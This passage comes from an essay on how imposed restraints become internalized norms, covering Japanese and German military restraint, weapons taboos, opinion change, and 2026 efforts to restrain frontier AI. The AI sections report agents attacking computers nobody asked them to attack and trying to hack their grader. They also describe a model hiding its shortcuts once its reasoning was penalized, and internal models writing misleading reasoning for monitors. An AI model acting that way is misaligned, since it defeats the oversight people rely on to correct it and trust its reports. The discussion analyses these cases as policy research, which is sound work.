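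But the politicians who stopped him cared about the ceiling, or at least had voters who did. Institutions reduce the number of people who have to believe in a rule for it to survive. A third of the members of either house of the Diet can block a constitutional amendment, and one party in the Bundestag can take the government to court. Samuels argues that Article 9 survived for decades because the pacifist left and the more pragmatic conservatives, neither of whom could have protected it alone, cooperated against those who wanted to revise it. The two groups wanted low military spending for quite different reasons.

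As both groups shrank, the protections that depended on custom failed first. Abe replaced the Bureau's director and Kishida promised to double defence spending, and neither step required a new law. The text of Article 9, which the two-thirds rule protects, has not changed.

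## How long internalization takes and what generational change does

Laws, offices and army training can keep a rule in force while many people still don't believe in it. How long they have to do this depends on how quickly people come to believe in the rule and whether the next generation believes in it too.

### Nine rules and their dates

The table gives the year each rule began and the first sign that it held without pressure. A sign counts if people kept or defended the rule when nobody was forcing them to and breaking it offered some advantage.

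| Rule | Began | First sign | Years | How the dates were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles limits on German arms | 1919 | None | – | Treaty signed; Germany openly repudiated the limits in 1935 |
| Limits on Finland's forces | 1947 | None | – | Peace treaty; Finland dropped most of the limits in 1990 |
| Japan's refusal to fight abroad | 1954 | 1991 | 37 | Upper-house resolution; Japan sent no troops to the Gulf War, at some cost to its standing with the United States |
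| West Germany's refusal to fight abroad (loosened in 1999) | 1955 | 1991 | 36 | Entry into NATO; Germany also stayed out of the Gulf War |
| German renunciation of nuclear weapons | 1954 | 1969 | 15 | Adenauer's declaration; Brandt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty after American pressure had eased |
| Non-use of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1965 | 20 | Last use in war; American planners rejected even nuclear devices that would do only conventional damage |
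| Ban on using gas | 1925 | 1945 | 20 | Geneva Protocol; the United States did not gas Japanese troops, though Japan could hardly retaliate |
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | 1974 | 0 | Biologists' letter; colleagues complied at once with no penalty |
| No gene-edited babies | 2015 | 2018 | 3 | Summit statement; Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui within a day |

Apart from the two scientific cases, the rules that took hold needed between 15 and 37 years. These figures are rough because a sign can appear only when events test the norm, and the norm may be older than the test. If the first sign in Japan was the political settlement after the crisis of 1960, the count from 1947 is 13 years instead of 37. The German nuclear figure could be longer. American troops still protected West Germany in 1969, and a sceptic who wants to see the rule hold while that protection is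 in doubt has to wait until 2026, which makes the figure 72 years.

Finland complied for 43 years, which is longer than any of the successful rules took to be internalized, by the table's dates. Decades of compliance evidently do not produce conviction by themselves. The scientists were quick, partly because they were a small profession with shared training and had to agree on something fairly narrow. But the biologists' agreement was already weakening by 1976.

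### Replacement and conversion

Public opinion can change through conversion, in which living people change their views. As Firebaugh points out in *Where does social change come from?*, it can also change through cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones with different views come of age. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, note that replacement is gradual, while conversion can transform opinion quickly and across a much broader part of the population.

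Repeated surveys can separate the two even if they never question the same person twice, as long as they record each respondent's year of birth. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, sets out one version of the arithmetic. Let s be a birth cohort's share of the population and y the level of support within it, with 0 for the earlier survey and 1 for the later one. Then

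change in support = replacement + conversion + interaction.

Conversion is the sum over cohorts of s₀(y₁ − y₀), the change in each cohort's support weighted by its original share of the population. Replacement is the sum of (s₁ − s₀)y₀ for the cohorts present in both surveys, plus s₁y₁ for each cohort that has entered, minus s₀y₀ for each that has left. The interaction is the sum of (s₁ − s₀)(y₁ − y₀), which is positive if the cohorts growing as a share of the population are also becoming more supportive.

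Keskintürk applies this to American support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from about 37 per cent in the early 1970s to 16 per cent in the early 1990s. Summed over five-year steps, replacement accounts for about 11 points of the fall and conversion for about 9, with almost no interaction. The conversion figure also includes any effect of growing older, and it measures only net movement, so people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

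Conversion can make support for a rule grow much faster. Suppose 2 per cent of the electorate is replaced each year, older voters support a rule at 40 per cent, and newer voters support it at 80 per cent. Each year replacement adds 2 per cent of the 40-point difference, or 0.8 points, so support rises from 40 to 60 per cent in 25 years. If support in both groups also rises by one point a year through conversion, total support grows by 1.8 points a year and reaches 60 per cent in about 11 years. Replacement then accounts for about 9 of the 20 points and conversion for about 11.

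The example also depends on newcomers supporting the rule much more than their elders do. If only 50 per cent of newcomers supported it, replacement alone could never raise total support above 50 per cent.

### West Germans and democracy

West German democracy is the best-measured case of a society adopting imposed norms. The process started badly. In November 1945, surveys by OMGUS, the American military government, found that 53 per cent of adults in its zone thought National Socialism was a good idea badly carried out. In August 1947, the figure was 55 per cent. The share who called it a bad idea rose to 48 per cent in July 1946 but fell to 35 per cent about a year later. Hardship may have soured people on the occupation, or they may have become less guarded with the occupier's interviewers.

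The young were the most sympathetic to Nazism. In August 1947, 68 per cent of those under 30, who had gone to school or come of age under Hitler, chose the "good idea" answer. This would have alarmed anyone who expected generational change to make Germany democratic. Knatz (2024) studies a 1950 group discussion among young fashion-design apprentices and finds that they had distanced themselves emotionally from National Socialism but kept antidemocratic, racist and antisemitic feelings in altered form.

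In 1951, almost half of West Germans surveyed still said things had gone best for Germany between 1933 and 1939, according to History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times*. By the 1960s, an overwhelming majority said things had gone best under the Federal Republic. Dalton's *Changing Political Cultures* reports that a bare majority preferred democracy in the early 1950s and nearly everyone did by the mid-1960s. The share who thought members of parliament represented the public interest doubled between 1951 and 1964.

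Most of this increase must have come from conversion rather than replacement. At 2 per cent a year, replacement would have changed about 30 per cent of the electorate in 15 years. Even if every new voter had been a convinced democrat, support would have risen only from about 50 to 65 per cent, provided that the voters who died were typical and the rest kept their views. The converts must have included many of the under-30s of 1947, who by then were in their thirties and forties and made up much of the electorate.

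Dalton credits stable government, growing experience of democratic procedures, and the arrival of new generations. Prosperity surely helped. Some West German respondents may only have learned which answers were considered respectable, but that is also a sign of a norm, since twenty years earlier nobody was expected to give those answers.

*Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) found that after reunification in 1990, East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, even allowing for their economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. The paper calculated that the two populations would need one to two generations to converge. Convergence has since slowed, and even people born after reunification partly share their parents' preferences, so generational replacement changes attitudes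 more slowly than the simple example suggests.

West Germans changed their minds about democracy in about 15 years, while East Germans are taking several decades to change theirs about the role of the state. This is possibly because nobody's livelihood in 1960 depended on dictatorship, whereas redistribution remained an ordinary political question on which East and West Germans could reasonably disagree.

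### How much adults change

The German conversion is surprising because many sociologists have long argued that adults rarely change. Karl Mannheim argued in the 1920s that events in youth shape a generation's lifelong outlook. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart later made a similar argument about values. He proposed that people who grow up in prosperity take material security for granted and care more about self-expression, so a society's values shift decades after it becomes rich. Dalton describes this pattern in West Germany, where the young and better educated took up new political goals after the economic miracle.

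Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how settled adults' attitudes and habits are. They examined 183 of them, using American surveys that questioned the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they only waver around a settled view, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well.

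One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had only been wavering, about half of them, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 or so, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

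Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40 per cent of the items, and no item showed lasting change in more than 5 per cent of the sample. Where age made a difference, lasting change was usually more common among the young, and on some questions it disappeared after age 30. Attitudes to gay rights were an exception, with lasting change on all six questions.

These results don't rule out what happened in West Germany, because Kiley and Vaisey's model sets aside any shift that moves the whole population in the same direction, as a lost war or an economic miracle would be expected to do. They acknowledge this limitation. Each respondent's three interviews also covered only about four years. Other research finds somewhat more movement. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes growing evidence from long-running surveys that people change after major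 events in their own lives. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 items in five countries, finds that change within individuals is common but generally small.

Small changes can still add up if most people change in the same direction. Americans' tolerance of communists and atheists rose by about 23 points between 1954 and the early 1970s. Davis, in *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, attributes about 5 of those points to cohort replacement and another 4 to the better education of younger cohorts, which leaves more than half of the rise to other causes.

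Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose even faster, from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016, as Rosenfeld reports in *Moving a Mountain*. Kranjac and Wagmiller give several reasons why conversion was so strong on gay rights. Campaigners recast a religious question as one of civil rights, more people knew someone who was openly gay, and states that legalized same-sex marriage gave their residents a new standard of acceptable opinion. The last reason matters for imposed rules because it means a law can change the beliefs of people who did not ask for it. But Kranjac and Wagmiller also cite evidence of a backlash in some states that had not passed such a law, where hostility grew after the federal courts imposed same-sex marriage.

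### Whether restraint fades as witnesses die

Many commentators expect Japanese and German restraint to disappear as the people who remember the war die. Small Wars Journal's *"Japan First" in the Indo-Pacific* (2026) describes Prime Minister Takaichi's core supporters as a younger generation that has no memories of war and does not consider the pacifist constitution essential. If young people in general share this view, support for amending the constitution should be highest among the youngest voters and fall steadily with age.

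It doesn't. Jiji Press' *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments* (2026) reports a face-to-face survey of 1,172 people in May 2026.

| Age | Support for amending the constitution |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 47.7% |
| 30–39 | 48.0% |
| 40–49 | 59.4% |
| 50–59 | 61.4% |
| 60–69 | 60.5% |
| 70 and over | 45.6% |

The youngest and oldest respondents were similarly unenthusiastic about amending the constitution, though for different reasons. More than a quarter of those under 40 answered "don't know", while the over-70s were the only group in which more than 30 per cent wanted to keep the constitution unchanged. Among both people in their thirties and those over 70, more wanted to leave Article 9 alone than to amend it. Men and women differed by 18 points on amending the constitution, more than any two age groups did.

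Even the oldest group's reluctance owes little to direct memory. Someone aged 70 in 2026 was born in 1956, and someone who was five when the war ended is about 86. Most of the over-70s therefore learned about the war from parents and teachers, and many came of age in the 1960s and 1970s, when the postwar settlement was most secure. People in their fifties were young adults around the time of the Gulf War, which humiliated Japan. These formative experiences may explain the pattern better than the war does, but a single poll cannot separate the effects of a generation's history from those of its current age. The older polls Miyashita collected also count against the idea that memory sustained restraint, since support for revision fell as the war receded.

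On weapons, though, the young do look more hawkish. In *Tom Phuong Le's Japan's Aging Peace*, McClean, Dickson and colleagues (2023) debate Le's book, in which he predicts that Japanese antimilitarism will survive because schools and peace museums pass it on. Two of the reviewers, Marina Fujita Dickson and Yoichi Funabashi, cite in response a December 2022 *Asahi* newspaper poll in which 65 per cent of people in their twenties favoured weapons that could strike an attacker's bases, compared with 51 per cent of those in their seventies. The two polls are compatible if younger Japanese accept stronger forces without much caring whether the constitution mentions them.

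Peace education may also teach people to value peace without settling which policies that requires. *"Peace" or National Interest?* (Machida 2025) reports a survey experiment about the 2015 laws that allowed Japan to fight for its partners. Presenting the laws as a contribution to peace made respondents significantly more willing to support the use of force, while appealing to the national interest had no significant effect. Young Japanese could inherit their grandparents' attachment to peace and still disagree with them about the use of force.

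German polls on nuclear weapons have a larger age difference. In one cited by Rombach, 44 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 supported a German bomb, while 91 per cent of those aged 45 to 54 opposed one. The subgroups in such polls are often small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Nobody in either age group remembers the Second World War, but the older group were children or teenagers during the mass German protests against new American missiles in 1983. The younger group has come of age during Russia's war in Ukraine.

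The young may change their views as they get older. *Does Demography Determine Democratic Attitudes?* (2022) separates the effects of age and birth cohort on support for democracy in Western countries, and finds that support rises with age but that recent cohorts start from a lower level. If attitudes to nuclear weapons work similarly, some, but not all, of today's young supporters of a German bomb will stop supporting it as they age.

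Generational change among leaders may matter more than change among voters, because there are so few leaders. A lesson that only a few hundred senior people learned first-hand could disappear within a decade or two. *Generations and policy change* argues that Germany's economic policy changed as officials who had lived through the Depression, the collapse of democracy and total war were replaced by officials who had grown up in affluence, though the paper is about state intervention in the economy, not the use of force.

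### Shocks, and why norms can go faster than they come

Support for amending Japan's constitution rose from 46.4 to 53.2 per cent in the year before the 2026 Jiji poll. Generational replacement could hardly have produced more than 2 of those 6.8 points, even if every new voter had favoured amendment and every voter who died had opposed it. The rest must be due to people changing their minds or to sampling error. China's reaction to Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan and her campaign for amendment both fell within that year.

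Such shifts do not always last. Miyashita found surges in Japanese support for larger armed forces in the late 1960s and around 1980, but both faded. German opinion also seems to have shifted after the invasion of Ukraine and then partly shifted back. Rombach cites a 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Germans supported keeping American nuclear weapons in the country, and a later one in which 59 per cent were opposed.

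This is how people with settled views would behave, and it suggests that a shock has lasting effects mainly if something else sustains the new opinion. Kiley and Vaisey find that changes persist best when they have outside support. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun still owns it the following year. Similarly, Japan's new missiles and the units trained to use them will remain after the alarm of 2022 has faded.

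People can turn against a norm as fast as they can come to support it, so the arithmetic of opinion is no reason to expect norms to disappear faster than they form. But a norm that has grown mainly through generational replacement is vulnerable to a swing in opinion. In the worked example, turnover adds 0.8 points a year, so a swing against the rule as large as the one in the Jiji poll would cancel more than eight years of growth.

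Asymmetries also exist outside public opinion. A single government can break a rule such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, even if every other government keeps it. The gain from breaking a rule, G in the inequality pS + C ≥ G, can rise suddenly when a neighbour invades or an ally wavers, while the internal cost C usually builds up over years. Governments can also act without waiting for the public, as Japan's did when it lifted the ban on exporting lethal weapons.

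A rule that lapses in this way may be easier to restore than one whose supporters have died or changed their minds. Both sides broke the ban on gas in the First World War, but governments renewed it afterward because much of the public still found gas repugnant. Many Japanese voters would likewise support restoring the ban on arms exports, at least until exporting weapons has become normal to people too young to remember the ban.

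## Restraint on dangerous AI among states, firms and researchers today

Companies made their first detailed promises to restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, in 2023. The quickest of the state rules discussed so far took about 15 years to hold without pressure, so it would be surprising if anyone had fully internalized a rule about AI by the end of 2026. But there could already be early signs. The weakest is stated support, because speakers give up little by offering it. Keeping a rule despite losing money, staff or a lead over rivals is better evidence of conviction. Habit, when people keep the rule without weighing it up each time, comes closest to internalization.

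### What makes AI dangerous

In current proposals, "dangerous AI" means frontier AI that could cause a catastrophe and that its developers cannot reliably control or protect from misuse, such as in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has warned of the less familiar danger, loss of control, saying that autonomous systems "may evade human oversight and control" (quoted by Lord Fairfax of Cameron in a January debate; Parallel Parliament, 2026).

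A mild version of this has already happened. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

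Some proposals would prohibit superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others would draw the line earlier, at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. Such self-improvement has partly begun. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

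A rule needs a threshold that outsiders can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that the industry limit AI development using a shared measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of a test text that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

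perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Inspectors could check perplexity far more easily than they could decide whether a system was superintelligent. But companies train their models further after teaching them to predict text, so two models that started with the same perplexity can end up with very different abilities. Perplexity also depends on the text used for the test.

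### The rules on offer

Proposed rules for AI vary a good deal in how much they would demand and how many parties have accepted them.

| Rule | Who had accepted it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build no superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | No government or leading company |
| Limit the speed at which AI improves itself | Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI in principle, if others do the same |
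| Let outsiders check safety work from inside the company | Anthropic; five other companies have accepted outside audits |
| Test models for dangerous abilities and publish a safety framework | Most leading Western companies; California also requires large developers to publish a framework |
| Don't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning | Google, as a stated practice; many researchers recommend it |

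Companies probably give up the least by following the last two rules in the table, so following them is weak evidence of how a company would treat the first.

### States

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, a group of large economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People would have to be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they managed those risks. The fourth guardrail, which is broader, is that AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands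 of bad actors.

Burnham was acting on advice from the government's AI Security Institute. Faisal reports that its leaders wrote to Burnham the day before, saying there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

Britain has sacrificed little for its campaign so far. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered to test their models, but did not require them to accept. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it passes its own AI law. Waiting may be sensible, because a British law alone would not slow American or Chinese companies, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs both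 countries on board. But without a law, a later prime minister could drop the policy without repealing anything. The more durable steps are a new cabinet committee and another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI and defending public services.

China's statements became more alarmed in the same month. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) reports that the country's economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an explosion in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. A LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this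 the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay in a party journal is better evidence than a speech to foreign diplomats, because its main readers are Chinese officials. But nobody outside China knows of a Chinese company that has held back a model because of such worries. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models (the numbers that make a model work), and nobody can recall published weights. China already makes companies register public chatbots, so it could enforce a safety law at home if its leaders wanted to. For the companies, that would be external enforcement, and it would not show what the leaders themselves believed.

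The American government has sent its AI companies inconsistent messages. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

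The designation penalized a company that had insisted on a rule, whereas S in the inequality pS + C ≥ G is the penalty for breaking one. One can defend the government's position without rejecting restraint, because elected officials have a much better claim than a contractor to decide how an army fights. On that view, the dispute is about who applies the limits. Either way, other companies have now seen that insisting on limits can bring a penalty.

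Four days after the appeals ruling, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably, as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

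All three governments have therefore stated some support for restraint, but none has yet given up a military or commercial advantage for it. Restraint has also not had time to become a habit for any of them.

### Voters

Restraint could still take root in democracies if voters demanded it, as Japanese and German voters did on the use of force. Surveys suggest that they might. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. A poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie reports that British polls in 2026 found support for AI regulation as high as 89 per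 cent, and thinks a bill could attract both Green voters and those of the right-wing party Reform UK.

The Gallup result is the most useful because the question mentioned a drawback of the rules. But "more slowly" is vague, and Americans' answers about nuclear weapons changed greatly once a scenario gave the number of soldiers who would die. Nobody knows how many of the 80 per cent would still want rules that delayed a cancer drug or let China take the lead. People who support regulation may also care more about prices or immigration when they vote.

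### Firms

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to its models' abilities. If a model reached a certain level of danger before the safeguards for that level were ready, the company would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks of their own, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same.

Competition then weakened the promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

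That July Kaplan and Pachocki both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask for a slowdown itself, though news reports, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented it as a call for one.

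A company could sincerely ask for a speed limit on AI development while building AI as fast as possible. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 10 to a company when its rivals are racing, because obeying would leave it behind, but only 4 when they hold back. If its internal cost C is 5 and nobody enforces the rule, the company will break it when its rivals race and keep it when they hold back. Such a company does hold the norm, but not strongly enough to follow it when its rivals don't. However, a company with no internal cost could make the same public statements, since they commit it to nothing until everyone else agrees.

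A company's conduct while its rivals are still racing is therefore better evidence. Anthropic has provided the most evidence of this kind, beginning with its loss to the Pentagon. It has also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. A company that lets them in raises p, its chance of being caught, although it could presumably send them away. Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

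Critics are less impressed. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown when the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can gain from a limit that preserves the current ranking, and Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would not give up commercial advantage. He also says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, so outside investors now have a stake in how fast it develops AI.

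Amodei's account of how good practices spread also relies more on self-interest than on conviction. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the peer pressure in Finnemore and Sikkink's second stage, and it will work as long as skilled people care about safety and can choose their employer. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

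### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

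OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. That delay did set Anthropic back, though probably only a little.

Withholding a finished model may be weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, even though the company has already paid to build it. The company can still use the model for its own research, where it may be worth more than it would earn from customers. Recursive self-improvement would also happen in internal research, so a company that kept its best models to itself could obey a rule against unsafe releases and still bring about the danger that Burnham and Amodei most fear. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

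The closest companies come to habitual restraint is testing models before release and publishing some of the results, which the leading American developers now do fairly routinely. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so it is now harder to tell whether they would keep testing and publishing without being required to.

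### Researchers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, were among the first to sign, and more than 100,000 people signed later.

The condition resembles the one in the biologists' letter of 1974, which asked for a pause until someone had assessed the hazards. But Paul Berg and the other signatories were giving up their own experiments, while few of the best-known people who signed the 2025 statement were trying to build superintelligence. Signatures had been a poor guide to behaviour before. In March 2023 the same institute asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. None did, and Elon Musk,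 who had signed, launched a new AI company that year.

Surveys find that concern is common in the field but often shallow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The sample was small, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

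The 1,171 employee signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are more informative in one way, because the signers work on the technology they want to be able to slow. Signing was probably not very risky, since senior figures at several companies had signed too. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice. An Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns a few days before Amodei's September essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Such departures are evidence of conviction, but they may also leave a company with fewer employees who object.

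### A working rule about reasoning

Researchers have come closest to a shared professional habit on a narrow technical question, how training should treat a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs of cheating. If training penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down its plan. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommended protecting the ability to monitor this reasoning.

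Google says that it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that did so by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

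Google treated the accident as a mistake and disclosed it, as one would expect from a company that accepts the rule. The rule also serves Google's interests, because a developer wants to know when its model is cheating. Breaking the rule brings little gain, which makes restraint easier. That could change if the models' reasoning stops being informative. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version for the monitors.

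### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both lead authors on the 2025 paper, later worked on safety at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust", because the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

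The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the problem, as it was explained to Korbak, was the way the researcher had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

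The public record does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it works with. But an employer that wanted to silence critics could also cite a confidentiality policy. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in other employees.

The dispute matters for internalization because it could affect whether researchers take their concerns to outsiders. Several scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans to edit human embryos objected privately but told nobody who could stop him. The AI researchers at least seem to believe that their duty includes informing outsiders, and the plans for audits and embedded evaluators depend on employees speaking frankly to the people doing the checking. If OpenAI's staff conclude that they could lose their jobs for this, many will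 say less, whatever the company intended. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their own managers, but it does not clearly cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR.

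## How AI restraint compares with weapons taboos

People who want governments to restrain dangerous AI often take nuclear arms control as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. These works cover the early handling of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international agencies and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Many also explain why the comparison is weak. AI is mostly software, it changes faster than institutions can respond, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its dangers.

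Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it helps to know when a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, inspectors cannot account for software as they do for uranium, so researchers looking for something physical to control instead have settled on computer chips.

Shulman (2011) argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to coordinate. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI worse placed on all of them. The table uses a slightly different list of dimensions, based on what seems to have mattered in the cases of imposed and voluntary restraint.

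| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Gas warfare, 1915–18 | None so far |
| Clear line | Any nuclear explosion in war | Any toxic chemical used as a weapon, with disputes over tear gas | Several proposals, none agreed |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Industrial chemicals | Very large, often from the same models |
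| Prestige or stigma | Prestige for owning them, stigma for using them | Stigma | Mostly prestige |
| Number of actors | Nine states | Eight states declared stocks | A few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Verification | Nobody can hide an attack; inspectors track uranium and plutonium | Inspectors visit plants and test samples | No international inspections |
| Protection for those who abstain | Allies' guarantees, for some | Threat of retaliation, later a treaty | Nothing comparable |
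| Time for the norm to hold | About 20 years | About 20 years | Unknown; many expect human-level AI within 10 |

### Catastrophe and a clear line

AI has caused nothing like Hiroshima or Ypres. If governments act only after a disaster, restraint will come late, and too late if the first disaster is a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

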